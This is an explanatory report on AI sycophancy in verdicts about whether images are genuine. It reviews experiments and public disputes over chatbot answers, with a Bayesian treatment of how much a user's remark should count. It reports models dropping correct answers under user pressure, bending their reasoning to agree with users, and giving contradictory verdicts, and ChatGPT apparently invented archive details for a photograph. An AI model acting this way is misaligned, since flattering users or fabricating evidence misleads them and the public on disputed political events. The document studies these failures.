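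Their results also fit the idea of a truth margin. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the 14 models abandoned 43% of their initially correct answers on the hardest geography questions, which none of three reference models could answer, and 11% on the easiest. For history questions, the figures were 42% and 9%. The models were not unusually likely to abandon correct answers on politics and society, but there were only 119 of these questions, and all had settled answers.

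Larger models were better at resisting users' wrong opinions, but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user was also wrong. A larger model might therefore be more likely to hold firm when a user calls a genuine photograph fake, but no more likely to correct itself when it has mistaken a forgery for a real picture and the user also believes it is real.

Studies seem at first to disagree about whether expertise sways a model. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, users' claims to be experts made little difference. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in seven models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The rate at which a model adopted users' wrong answers varied by no more than 4.4% between those who claimed to be beginners, intermediates and experts. Yet of the remarks that De Marez and colleagues tried,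 the one citing an expert's support had the strongest effect.

Most of the contradiction disappears when we distinguish the user's expertise from someone else's. Models seem to discount what users say about their own qualifications, but not about somebody else's. If this also holds for photographs, Glenn would have little influence on the verdict by writing "I'm a forensic analyst and I think this is fake", and more by writing "a forensic analyst says this is fake". The assistant can't check either claim, so whose expertise is cited is a poor reason to treat them differently.

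### Inside the model

Wang and colleagues also examined where in a model the user's opinion takes effect. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent the text. After any layer, researchers can work out which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer and the user's wrong answer scored about the same in the early layers, whether or not the user had given an opinion. From about layer 16 of 32, the correct answer scored higher when the user had given no opinion, but the user's answer scored higher when they had, and clearly dominated from around layer 19.

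To test whether these late layers caused the agreement, the researchers ran the model with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, then copied the internal numbers of a late layer from one run into the other. Copying from the neutral run into the run with the opinion reduced agreement by 36%. Copying the other way made the model agree with a user's opinion that was not in its prompt. The internal numbers were nearly indistinguishable whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, which helps explain why claimed expertise had so little effect.

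Wang and colleagues describe the user's opinion as overriding what the model has learned. That doesn't quite fit their measurements, in which the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the user gave an opinion. Deliberate flattery is also a poor description, at least in this model, because it would involve settling on the correct answer and then hiding it.

The seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion on 63.7% of questions on average. This figure is not comparable with the switching rates above, because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. It therefore reflects both ignorance and sensitivity to pressure.

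### When the reasoning about an image bends

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. This might help with images, because a model that first records what it sees could check the user's claim against that record. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five such models on clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs from a test of racial stereotypes. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in five ways, from a bare "The answer is X" to a claim that everyone the user had consulted agreed. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five wordings.

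| Model | User asserts it with the question | User asserts it after the model has answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |

Islam and colleagues looked for four signs that the reasoning itself had bent toward the user. If Glenn tells the assistant that the Market Square photograph is fake, they might look like this:

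- The description of the picture changes. The assistant had described the officer's shadow as normal, and now says that it falls at the wrong angle.
- The user's belief becomes a reason to reconsider. The assistant writes that since Glenn considers the picture fake, its first reading was probably mistaken.
- The conclusion reverses without new evidence. The assistant lists good reasons to think the picture is genuine, then calls it fake.
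- The assistant reaches the right answer, then constructs an alternative. It grants that the picture looks authentic, then reinterprets ordinary compression as a trace of AI generation so that Glenn can be right.

An assistant's mention of Glenn's belief doesn't by itself show that its verdict shifted toward his politics. An assistant that checks the shadow because he brought it up, and finds nothing wrong with it, has handled his claim properly.

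Three of the five models tested also judged whether these signs were present. Their combined labels agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and the researchers found no consistent tendency for a judge to favour its own answers. The reasoning and the answer nearly always went the same way, and it was very rare for the reasoning to stay sound while only the answer shifted toward the user's belief. Glenn therefore couldn't protect himself by reading the explanation, because a biased verdict would usually come with a biased explanation.

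The researchers then tested whether the reasoning caused the answer. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it answer again with the user's claim still in the prompt. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematical figures but only 31.4% on pathology slides. The maths result may partly reflect a model completing an argument that already pointed to the answer. That makes the pathology result more striking, because models often sided with the user even with correct reasoning in front of them.

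Verdicts on photographs are probably more like answers about the pathology slides than answers to the maths questions. The slide questions required a yes or no based on how something looked, with few intermediate steps that a reader could check. They also produced the most sycophancy of the four sets. When the user objected after a correct first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the wrong answer on the slides 95.5% of the time. However, none of the questions was about whether an image was authentic, and newer models may behave differently. *To See or To Please* doesn't fill this gap, because it tests models on blank images and not on how they respond to users' beliefs.

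The bare statement "The answer is X" had the largest effect, though it looks like the weakest claim. When it came with the question, it changed 58% of answers on average, compared with 45% when the user claimed to be an expert and 30% for "I believe the correct answer is X". If models changed their answers to please the user, a belief the user presents as their own should presumably have more effect than a bare statement. Models may instead treat the bare statement as part of the question, like a hint printed on an exam paper.

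### The case for listening to the user

That possibility raises a serious objection to most research on sycophancy. What a user says is information, and a sensible reasoner takes it into account. In these experiments the researchers make sure the user is wrong, but the model can't know that. Outside the laboratory, people who volunteer an answer are often right. Averaged over topics, the models that Seo and colleagues tested gave up about 20% of their correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one, but they also corrected 53% of their wrong answers when the user suggested the right one, which they would not have done if they had ignored the user.

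Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) develop this objection in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of a broader and mostly useful process, in which a model revises its answer based on what its prompt contains. On this view, the model errs by giving the user's word more weight than it deserves.

In one study, four models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) were given multiple-choice questions that each could answer correctly. The prompts added a claim supporting the same wrong answer each time, but attributed it to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. Credible outside sources changed far more answers than the user did, although the user's belief should have the most influence if models agree in order to please. Models also followed a source more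 often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would read the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. A separate task confirmed that the models could distinguish the two conditions and act on the difference. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both, which we would not expect if the models were tailoring their answers to the reader.

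A less sycophantic model was not necessarily more discerning. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 usually kept its own answer even when it had good reason to change it. In two smaller open models, the researchers also set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. The models then agreed less with users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed.

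This is good evidence that seeking immediate approval doesn't fully explain why models defer to claims. Training could still be a cause. A model that earned high ratings for agreeing might acquire a general habit of deferring that could persist when no user is watching. In both conditions of the audience test, models were also told that only factual correctness would count, so they had one less reason to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

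Some findings don't fit the objection. Unsupported claims had more influence when they came from the user than when they came from an acquaintance, though neither offered any evidence. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, the most influential wording was "we", which adds nothing to the case for an answer. An expert's opinion had no more influence than a beginner's on the small models that Wang and colleagues studied, though it should have if the models were weighing testimony sensibly.

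The objection is also weaker for disputed political images than for exam questions. A stranger who says the answer is B probably has some reason for thinking so. When Glenn says a picture embarrassing to the police is fake, he is saying what many supporters of the police would say whether or not it was fake.

### How much a remark should count

Bayes' rule makes that difference precise. What matters is how much more often the person would make the remark if the picture were fake than if it were genuine. Suppose that the assistant has examined the Market Square photograph and puts the chance that it is genuine at 0.70. Suppose also that partisans like Glenn say "fake" about 90% of the fakes that hurt their side and 80% of the genuine pictures that do. After his remark, the chance that the photograph is genuine should be:

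(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.56 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.675

So Glenn's opinion is evidence, but it should lower the estimate by less than three percentage points. A reliable witness's word should lower it much more. If someone who was in the square says "fake" for 90% of fakes and only 10% of genuine pictures, the same calculation puts the probability that the picture is genuine at 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.21, so the assistant should change its verdict.

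If Ruth is as partisan as Glenn but in the other direction, the rule gives the results below. The two middle columns show how often each person would make the remark in each case.

| Remark | If the picture is genuine | If it is fake | Chance it is genuine, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn says "fake" | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Ruth says "genuine" | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Glenn says "genuine" | 20% | 10% | 82% |
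| Ruth says "fake" | 10% | 20% | 54% |
| A reliable witness says "fake" | 10% | 90% | 21% |

When Ruth and Glenn each say what suits their side, the assistant's estimates are about five percentage points apart. If an assistant with this starting point told Ruth "genuine" and Glenn "probably fake", their opinions could not justify the difference. On these figures, Glenn's opinion should reverse a verdict of "genuine" only if the assistant was less than 53% sure beforehand.

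A person's remarks deserve much more weight when they go against that person's own side. Glenn rarely concedes that a picture embarrassing to his side is genuine, so when he does, he probably has a reason. A reasonable assistant would therefore change its verdict more when Glenn says "genuine" than when he says "fake", whereas one that mirrored his politics might do the opposite and treat the concession as out of character. Comparing its responses to the two remarks separates reasonable updating from sycophancy more sharply than the size of the change does.

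Knowing a user's party but not their opinion of the picture should barely change the assistant's estimate that it is genuine. Glenn doesn't know what happened in Market Square just because he is conservative. His politics could be slight evidence if, say, police supporters made up 52% of the people who asked about fakes of this kind and 50% of those who asked about genuine pictures. The estimate would then fall from 70% to 69%. Once Glenn has called the picture fake, the assistant should use his politics to give that opinion less weight, because a partisan's verdict is weak evidence.

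An assistant usually can't tell a witness from a partisan. Glenn can write "I was there, and nobody hit anyone" without having been there. If a quarter of the people who write such things are reliable witnesses and the rest are partisans like him, the claim should lower the estimate to about 62%, not 21%. Repeating the claim more forcefully should add almost nothing. Details the assistant can check are worth more because they don't depend on trusting him.

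No assistant has the percentages used here, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* presents Bayes' rule as a standard for judging changes of mind, not as a description of how models make them. By that standard, even without exact figures, a remark can't justify a large change if someone would be about as likely to make it whichever answer was correct.

Even a justified change can mislead the person who prompted it. Suppose Glenn is a reliable witness, and the assistant lowers its estimate that the photograph is genuine to 21% because of what he told it, then reports only that figure. If he takes it for an independent opinion and combines it with his own memory of the day, he will count the same evidence twice and put the chance at only 3%. The assistant would serve him better by telling him that the picture itself looks more likely genuine than not, and that what he saw, if he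 was there, is strong evidence against it.

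## Four public disputes over chatbot verdicts, and what they can prove

Most experiments on sycophancy use questions with agreed answers. Public disputes instead involve images that people badly want to be genuine or fake, but nobody controls who asks about them or how. In four disputes from 2025 and 2026, a chatbot's wrong verdict became part of the argument. Most of the known replies came from Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Grok answers publicly when users tag it under a post, so journalists can find its mistakes much more easily than those ChatGPT or Gemini makes in a private chat.

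In several of these disputes, users got opposite answers about the same picture. To work out why, we need to know who asked, how they worded the question, and what other information the assistant had.

### Netanyahu's fingers and the café video

On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video. A blurry still seemed to show six fingers on his right hand, but the sixth was the bulge of his palm below the little finger. Many social media users concluded from the still that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead, a rumour that Iranian state media were already spreading.

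Grok gave both answers. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that on 13 March Grok told one user that the hand clearly showed six fingers, a "classic AI artifact", and that it had found no matching video from BFM TV, a French news channel, or any other mainstream outlet. NDTV (2026), an Indian broadcaster, quotes another reply in which Grok counted five fingers on each hand and attributed the apparent sixth finger to the camera angle and a red circle drawn on the still. Neither report includes the users' questions. The mention of BFM TV suggests that someone had wrongly credited the video to that channel. If so, Grok may have called the video fake partly because it looked in the wrong place.

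Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee and held up both hands. Grok called that video a deepfake too. In both replies that NDTV quotes, Grok gave as its reasons that no outlet had reported such an event and that "the original post" described the clip as made with unreleased AI. One reply begins "Yes, 100% sure", so the user had probably asked whether Grok was certain.

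The video was genuine. The café posted its own photographs of the visit, and Reuters verified the place and date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves to a September 2025 video of the café. Three expert teams consulted through the human rights group WITNESS found no significant evidence of manipulation. Automated detectors gave conflicting results, with one putting the chance that the clip was AI-generated at 96.9%, according to Chopra (2026) in *What's real anymore?*.

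The "fake" verdict suited Iran. On 16 March the Tasnim news agency, run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article claiming to prove that the café video was fake. According to *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the article relied on supposed visual flaws and a screenshot from an AI detector. Grok's replies added to the confusion on X, but Tasnim's case does not seem to have depended on them.

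A third video, posted on 17 March, showed Netanyahu with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee. According to NDTV, Grok told one user the video was satirical AI content and told another, who had asked a similar question, that it was authentic. Huckabee replied to Grok that he had been there.

Random variation alone could explain the Huckabee replies. In the café replies, Grok cited the text of the post as evidence, which suggests that the text influenced its verdicts. The person asking may not have written that post, but verdicts influenced in this way could still match users' politics. Ruth would probably come across the Market Square photograph in a post by protest organisers, and Glenn in a post by police supporters. If each tagged Grok there, they could get opposite verdicts even though Grok had inferred nothing about either of them. In that case, swapping their accounts but keeping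 the posts the same would not change the verdicts.

### The boat from Venezuela

On 2 September 2025 the US military struck a speedboat in the Caribbean. President Donald Trump posted a video of the attack and said the strike had killed 11 drug traffickers from a Venezuelan gang. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, accused the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, of passing off an AI video as proof. Ñáñez published an answer, which he attributed to Gemini, saying the video was very likely AI-generated. The answer described the explosion as a simplified, almost cartoonish animation and the water as unnatural. It also listed the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the footage as suspicious, although that is a normal marking on video released by a military.

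This is the only one of the four disputes in which we know the politics of the person who published the answer, and the verdict was what his government wanted. But we don't know what Ñáñez asked. CiberCuba's *Maduro's regime denies the authenticity of the video showing the attack* describes a screenshot in which the question was "What does Gemini say about this video?" In the version of the post that the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian printed, the same sentence reads more like the minister's introduction to the answer, and it would be an odd way to address Gemini. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* refers only to a conversation he "allegedly" had. None of these reports reproduces a full exchange. Ñáñez may have asked a neutral question, told Gemini that the video was fake, or kept asking until he got an answer he liked.

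Reuters ran the video through a manipulation-detection tool and found no sign of manipulation, but called this an initial check and said verification would continue (Stewart, Ali and Holland, 2025). Later evidence concerned the strike more than the video. Relatives and neighbours in the coastal town of San Juan de Unare confirmed to a Venezuelan news outlet that 11 men had died, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, had also said the footage appeared to be AI-generated. The following week he accused the United States of murdering the 11, according to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*.

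In December, US commanders showed members of Congress a longer video of the attack, which included further strikes on two survivors. Stewart (2025) reported that Democrats voiced distress while Republicans defended the strike as legal. Like the jurors in *They Saw a Protest*, members of both parties disagreed about what they had seen without doubting that it was real. The strike undoubtedly happened, and the clip Trump posted is very probably genuine.

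Poor image reading alone could explain Gemini's answer, whatever the minister's politics, since drone footage of an explosion looks little like ordinary video. Grok made a similar mistake. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* quotes a reply in which Grok also pointed to stylised explosions and unnatural water. The two models may have misread the same images in the same way. But Grok's reply also mentioned the Venezuelan officials' claim, so it may instead have taken its reasons from the Gemini answer that Ñáñez had published.

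Grok's reply began "Upon re-examination", which hints that it had backed down after a user challenged an earlier answer, but Gizmodo doesn't give the rest of the conversation.

### Sleeping troops in Los Angeles

In June 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of soldiers sleeping on floors there. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them and accused Trump of mistreating the troops. Critics replied that the pictures showed the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, under Joe Biden.

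Dirks (2025), writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, traced this claim to a ChatGPT answer that a woman had posted on X. Her profile described her as an open-source intelligence journalist. The answer looked well researched. It gave the photograph's title as "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)", dated it to 19 August 2021, and named the US military archive that had supposedly published it three days later.

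None of this was true. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of the archive for pictures with that label and publication date. The search found 78, and neither of Newsom's photographs was among them. CBS News independently established that the soldiers were in the loading dock of a federal building in Los Angeles.

We don't know what the woman asked ChatGPT. In posts quoted in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025), she wondered why new photographs were so grainy, and later wrote that they were clearly not from Afghanistan. She seems to have been curious about image quality rather than looking for a way to attack Newsom, although her own account can't rule that out. Others used the answer politically. Her post had 214,300 views in two days. Laura Loomer,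 a conservative commentator close to Trump, claimed instead that Newsom had used an AI photo, and her post had 341,000 views. The photograph couldn't be both an old picture from Kabul and an AI fake, but either claim would have discredited Newsom.

Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan in several replies. But when another user asked whether the fight between Newsom and Trump was real, it said the photographs were real and cited the Chronicle, according to The Daily Dot's *Being forced to sleep on the floor* (2025). A question about the fight would naturally lead a search to that day's news, while a question about a grainy picture's source might not.

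Another possible explanation is a mistaken match with a similar photograph. Reverse image searches by DW, the German broadcaster, found similar photographs of National Guard members lying in American parking garages in 2021. Confusion with those photographs could explain the wrong year, but not the wrong country. It also couldn't explain the archive details, which ChatGPT seems to have invented, much as Copilot invented its checks on the Myanmar photograph.

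Grok's other answers about the same protests don't fit a fixed lean against Newsom's party. The AI Incident Database includes a report that Grok corrected the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who had shared footage from 2020 as if it were new. Grok also debunked a photograph of bricks that users presented as proof that groups funded by George Soros were supplying rioters. Both corrections went against the right. Three verdicts are too few to rule out a lean, but they give no reason to suspect one.

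### The girl in Gaza

On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana, a photographer for the Associated Press (AP), took a picture of a girl pleading for food in a crowd in Gaza City. Aid agencies were warning of famine, while Netanyahu was saying that nobody in Gaza was starving. When an X account with many followers posted the photograph, Grok told users that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014.

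Some of the users' questions are still available. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, reports that one user asked "is this picture from 2014" and whether the account that had posted it was propagandist. Grok answered that the picture was from 2014 and that the false caption aligned with propaganda tactics. Another user only asked Grok to identify the photograph and got the same wrong story, so the error can't be explained entirely by agreement with a suspicious user. The leading question may still have contributed if it came first and Grok's later replies drew on its earlier ones.

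Grok made the same kind of mistake with a second photograph. A user asked "What year are these images from?" under a post in which the US senator Bernie Sanders accused Netanyahu of lying about starvation. Grok answered that they showed malnourished children in Yemen in 2016, and repeated this in French. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) established that AP had taken the photograph, of a mother and child, in Gaza on 23 July 2025. The user's question did not suggest which answer they wanted. Other users repeated both verdicts to argue that the press was using old pictures and that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

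After users objected and added context notes, Grok corrected itself early on 28 July, identifying the girl as Hana and giving the right date and place. The next day it again told people that the girl was Yazidi. The correction was probably sound, because the users who objected were right and could point to evidence. The repeated error suggests that a correction in one conversation did not carry over to others.

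The most convincing explanation for Grok's answer of "Iraq" is that the photograph resembled another one. Reuters photographers did take pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, and Dirga found one of a girl of similar age and features. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested that Grok's standing instructions may also have influenced the answer. The instructions, which xAI had published, told Grok to assume that media viewpoints on controversial questions were biased. This could make Grok distrust a newspaper photograph no matter who asked about it. But Grok cited Reuters to support its wrong answer, so it did not distrust the news media consistently.

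A single lean for or against Israel also doesn't explain both the Gaza and Netanyahu disputes, because Grok's errors about Gaza helped Netanyahu's government while its errors about his own videos hurt it. But the disputes were almost eight months apart, so changes to Grok could have reversed a lean in between.

### One missile video in English and Arabic

During the 2026 war, an AI-generated video showed many missiles falling in a uniform pattern, with no sound on impact. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* compares two wrong answers Grok gave about the video, one in English and one in Arabic. In English, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

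This difference doesn't establish that verdicts shift toward the user's politics. A user's language can hint at their politics, but a question in Arabic also uses different words and may bring up different sources. ASL19, which runs a Persian-language fact-checking service, doesn't quote the questions or report how often anyone asked them. We also can't say whether the difference favoured the user's side without knowing which answer an Arabic speaker would have wanted. Some would have welcomed Iranian strikes on Israel, while others lived in countries that Iran was attacking.

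ASL19's own explanation is the wording of the question. Alex Mahadevan, who directs Poynter's media literacy project, told the organisation that Grok's guess about what a picture shows depends partly on the words used to ask about it. ASL19 also cites an audit of five language models in which some adopted the vocabulary and causal logic of a political question and others resisted it. A model could copy a question's framing this way without inferring anything about who wrote it.

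Grok's answers varied about as much when nobody was comparing languages. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. One user asked Grok for the precise time and location of a video from the scene, and Grok placed it in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014. It told other users the same day that the video came from Kabul in 2021, and later that it did show Minab (Chandra, 2026, *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*). When a user pointed out that the news report Grok had linked to showed something else, Grok still said the footage was identical, which a simple tendency to agree with users would not explain.

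Some of the change during that day may have been reasonable, because news organisations were verifying the footage and Grok was clearly finding some of their work. ASL19's fact-checking service, Factnameh, had traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies rose from three on 27 February to 214 on 1 March, the day of the Peshawar and Kabul answers. The count covers every subject and doesn't show how many of those replies were right. Still, users who asked on the same day may have gotten different answers because Grok found a fact-check for one and missed it for another.

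In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, Grok sometimes reversed its verdicts too quickly for news to explain the change. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined about 130,000 posts on X, many of them about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok's answers to similar prompts alternated between confirming and denying that the airport had been destroyed, sometimes within the same minute. Grok also misread the video. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes replies that reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

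### Why the public record can't isolate politics

These contradictions prove that the verdicts were unstable. To show that the user's politics caused them, we would need to know the user's politics and that nothing else relevant had changed. Ñáñez's politics are clear but his prompt isn't, and we have no matching answer from Gemini to a supporter of the strike. We have several questions about the Gaza photographs but know little about the people who asked them. For the fingers and the café video, we have neither the questions nor information about who asked them.

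People with no stake in a dispute also get wrong and contradictory answers. In June 2025, the American public broadcaster NPR (2025) asked other chatbots about images linked to the Israel-Iran war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one picture was not from that war but attributed it to other military operations, while Claude said it couldn't authenticate the material. The Intercept's reporters also got conflicting answers from Gemini about the White House photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

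Another problem is that people tend to share the answers they like. Suppose again that an assistant has a 70% chance of calling the Market Square photograph genuine, whoever asks. A thousand supporters of the protest and a thousand supporters of the police each ask once, and post the answer only if it helps their side. The protest's supporters post about 700 screenshots of "genuine" verdicts, and the police's supporters post about 300 of "fake" verdicts. Every screenshot matches the politics of the person who posted it, even though users' politics had no effect on the assistant's verdicts.

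Ñáñez's post may be an example of selective publication, since he would have had little reason to publish Gemini's answer if it had told him that the video was real. Fact-checkers then add a second round of selection, because they have more reason to write about a wrong verdict that spreads than about a correct one that nobody disputes.

This evidence doesn't rule out sycophancy. An assistant that favoured its users' politics could have produced many of the same replies, and a shift of five or ten percentage points would be impossible to see among answers that reverse within a minute. To separate sycophancy from instability, researchers would have to ask the same question under the same post many times, changing only the user's apparent politics. Ordinary use of X doesn't produce such comparisons.

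## Who asks chatbots for verdicts, and what the answers do to belief

The disputes that reach the news are a tiny fraction of the verdicts people ask for. Between February and September 2025, X users made 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity, an AI search company. This is the September 2026 figure from *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), as cited by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*. An earlier version, circulated in February, counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

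People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users with opposing politics could therefore get opposite answers even if neither bot adapted its answers to the user. In the February version, the bots gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts that both had judged, and on 13.6% one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate, so these disagreements don't show that each bot took its own users' side.

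Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). The gap was much wider in the February version, which used 100 posts and reported 54.5% and 64.0%. More than half of the narrowing comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers rather than higher agreement between them and Grok. Because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other about four times in ten, agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy.

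### Questions with an audience

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 public requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of those Grok answered, 89.8% concerned a stated fact and only 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic. The true share of authenticity requests is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct", and someone who doubts a photograph might well write "is this real?" instead.

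Some of these messages aren't really requests. A supporter of the police who writes "@grok is this true?" under Ruth's post may only want to mock her. Wack and Warren used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify each message alongside the post it replied to, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. These labels are partly guesswork, since most of the messages say little more than "is this true?", but they suggest that a public request doesn't always show doubt or openness to either answer.

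Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Excluding requests that seemed insincere raised this to 53.2%. People therefore seem to question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, although this depends on Grok's verdicts being right.

Other fact-checking systems rarely confirm that something is true. Only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks were "true". In X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if it marks the post as misleading and enough raters with different outlooks find it helpful. If Ruth posts the Market Square photograph, no note displayed under her post can confirm that it is genuine, although one could appear under a post that calls it fake. A chatbot may be the only source that answers her directly.

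Grok is also much faster, with a typical reply time of 59 seconds in early 2026. When Wack and Warren checked, only 3.3% of the posts people had asked Grok about displayed a note, and the typical note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. According to the news site Indicator, a separate working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. If chatbots are replacing notes, that matters for political bias, because every reader of a post sees the same note, while Ruth and Glenn can each get their own reply from a chatbot.

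### Public replies and private chats

Grok's replies are public, but most reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. The typical reply was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. About 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, while more than a third asked for general information. In the sample, 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once.

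The overlap with Community Notes was small here too. Of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, and raters found 18.8% of those notes helpful enough to display. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note, so the volunteers don't seem to have been following Grok's replies.

Even a few readers can expose a bad answer. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a thread about education statistics in which Grok and then Perplexity endorsed a user's claim. Another user reworded the question and got a different answer from Perplexity. A third user's more detailed prompt brought out that the comparison between two states might be misleading. Users who objected to Grok's verdict on the photograph from Gaza also got it to correct itself, at least for a day.

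In a private chat, nobody else sees the answer unless the user shares it. Glenn's assistant may also have weeks of his questions and a stored note about his volunteering, whereas a public bot often receives only a post and a three-word question. Some users do ask Grok to joke about them based on their posts, so they evidently expect it to know something about them. If verdicts shift toward the user's politics, the shift is probably larger in private chats, where researchers can't observe it. Public requests are easier to count, but studying them may miss the problem.

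Private use of chatbots is common. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily. Only a small proportion of voters say they knowingly use them for information about politics and elections, but someone who asks whether a photograph is real may not consider the question political.

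### What a verdict does to the person who asked

Fact-checks from chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues report an experiment with 1,592 Americans that found an improvement similar to that in studies of professional fact-checking. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

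Readers don't seem to dismiss a fact-check just because AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still helped them tell true claims from false ones when they knew about the AI.

It is less clear which political side responds more to AI fact-checks. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes experiments run in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. In these experiments, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes an experiment with invented social media posts, which suggests that AI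 checks may work especially well on Republicans. Both findings may be true, because people can stop sharing a claim but still believe it.

The chatbot's politics matter less than one might expect. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checkers from GPT-5.1. One was told to reflect left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a bot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose a bot. The table shows the average change in trust.

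| Headline and verdict | Both bots in turn | Bot of the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot says "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, bot says "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, bot says "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot says "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

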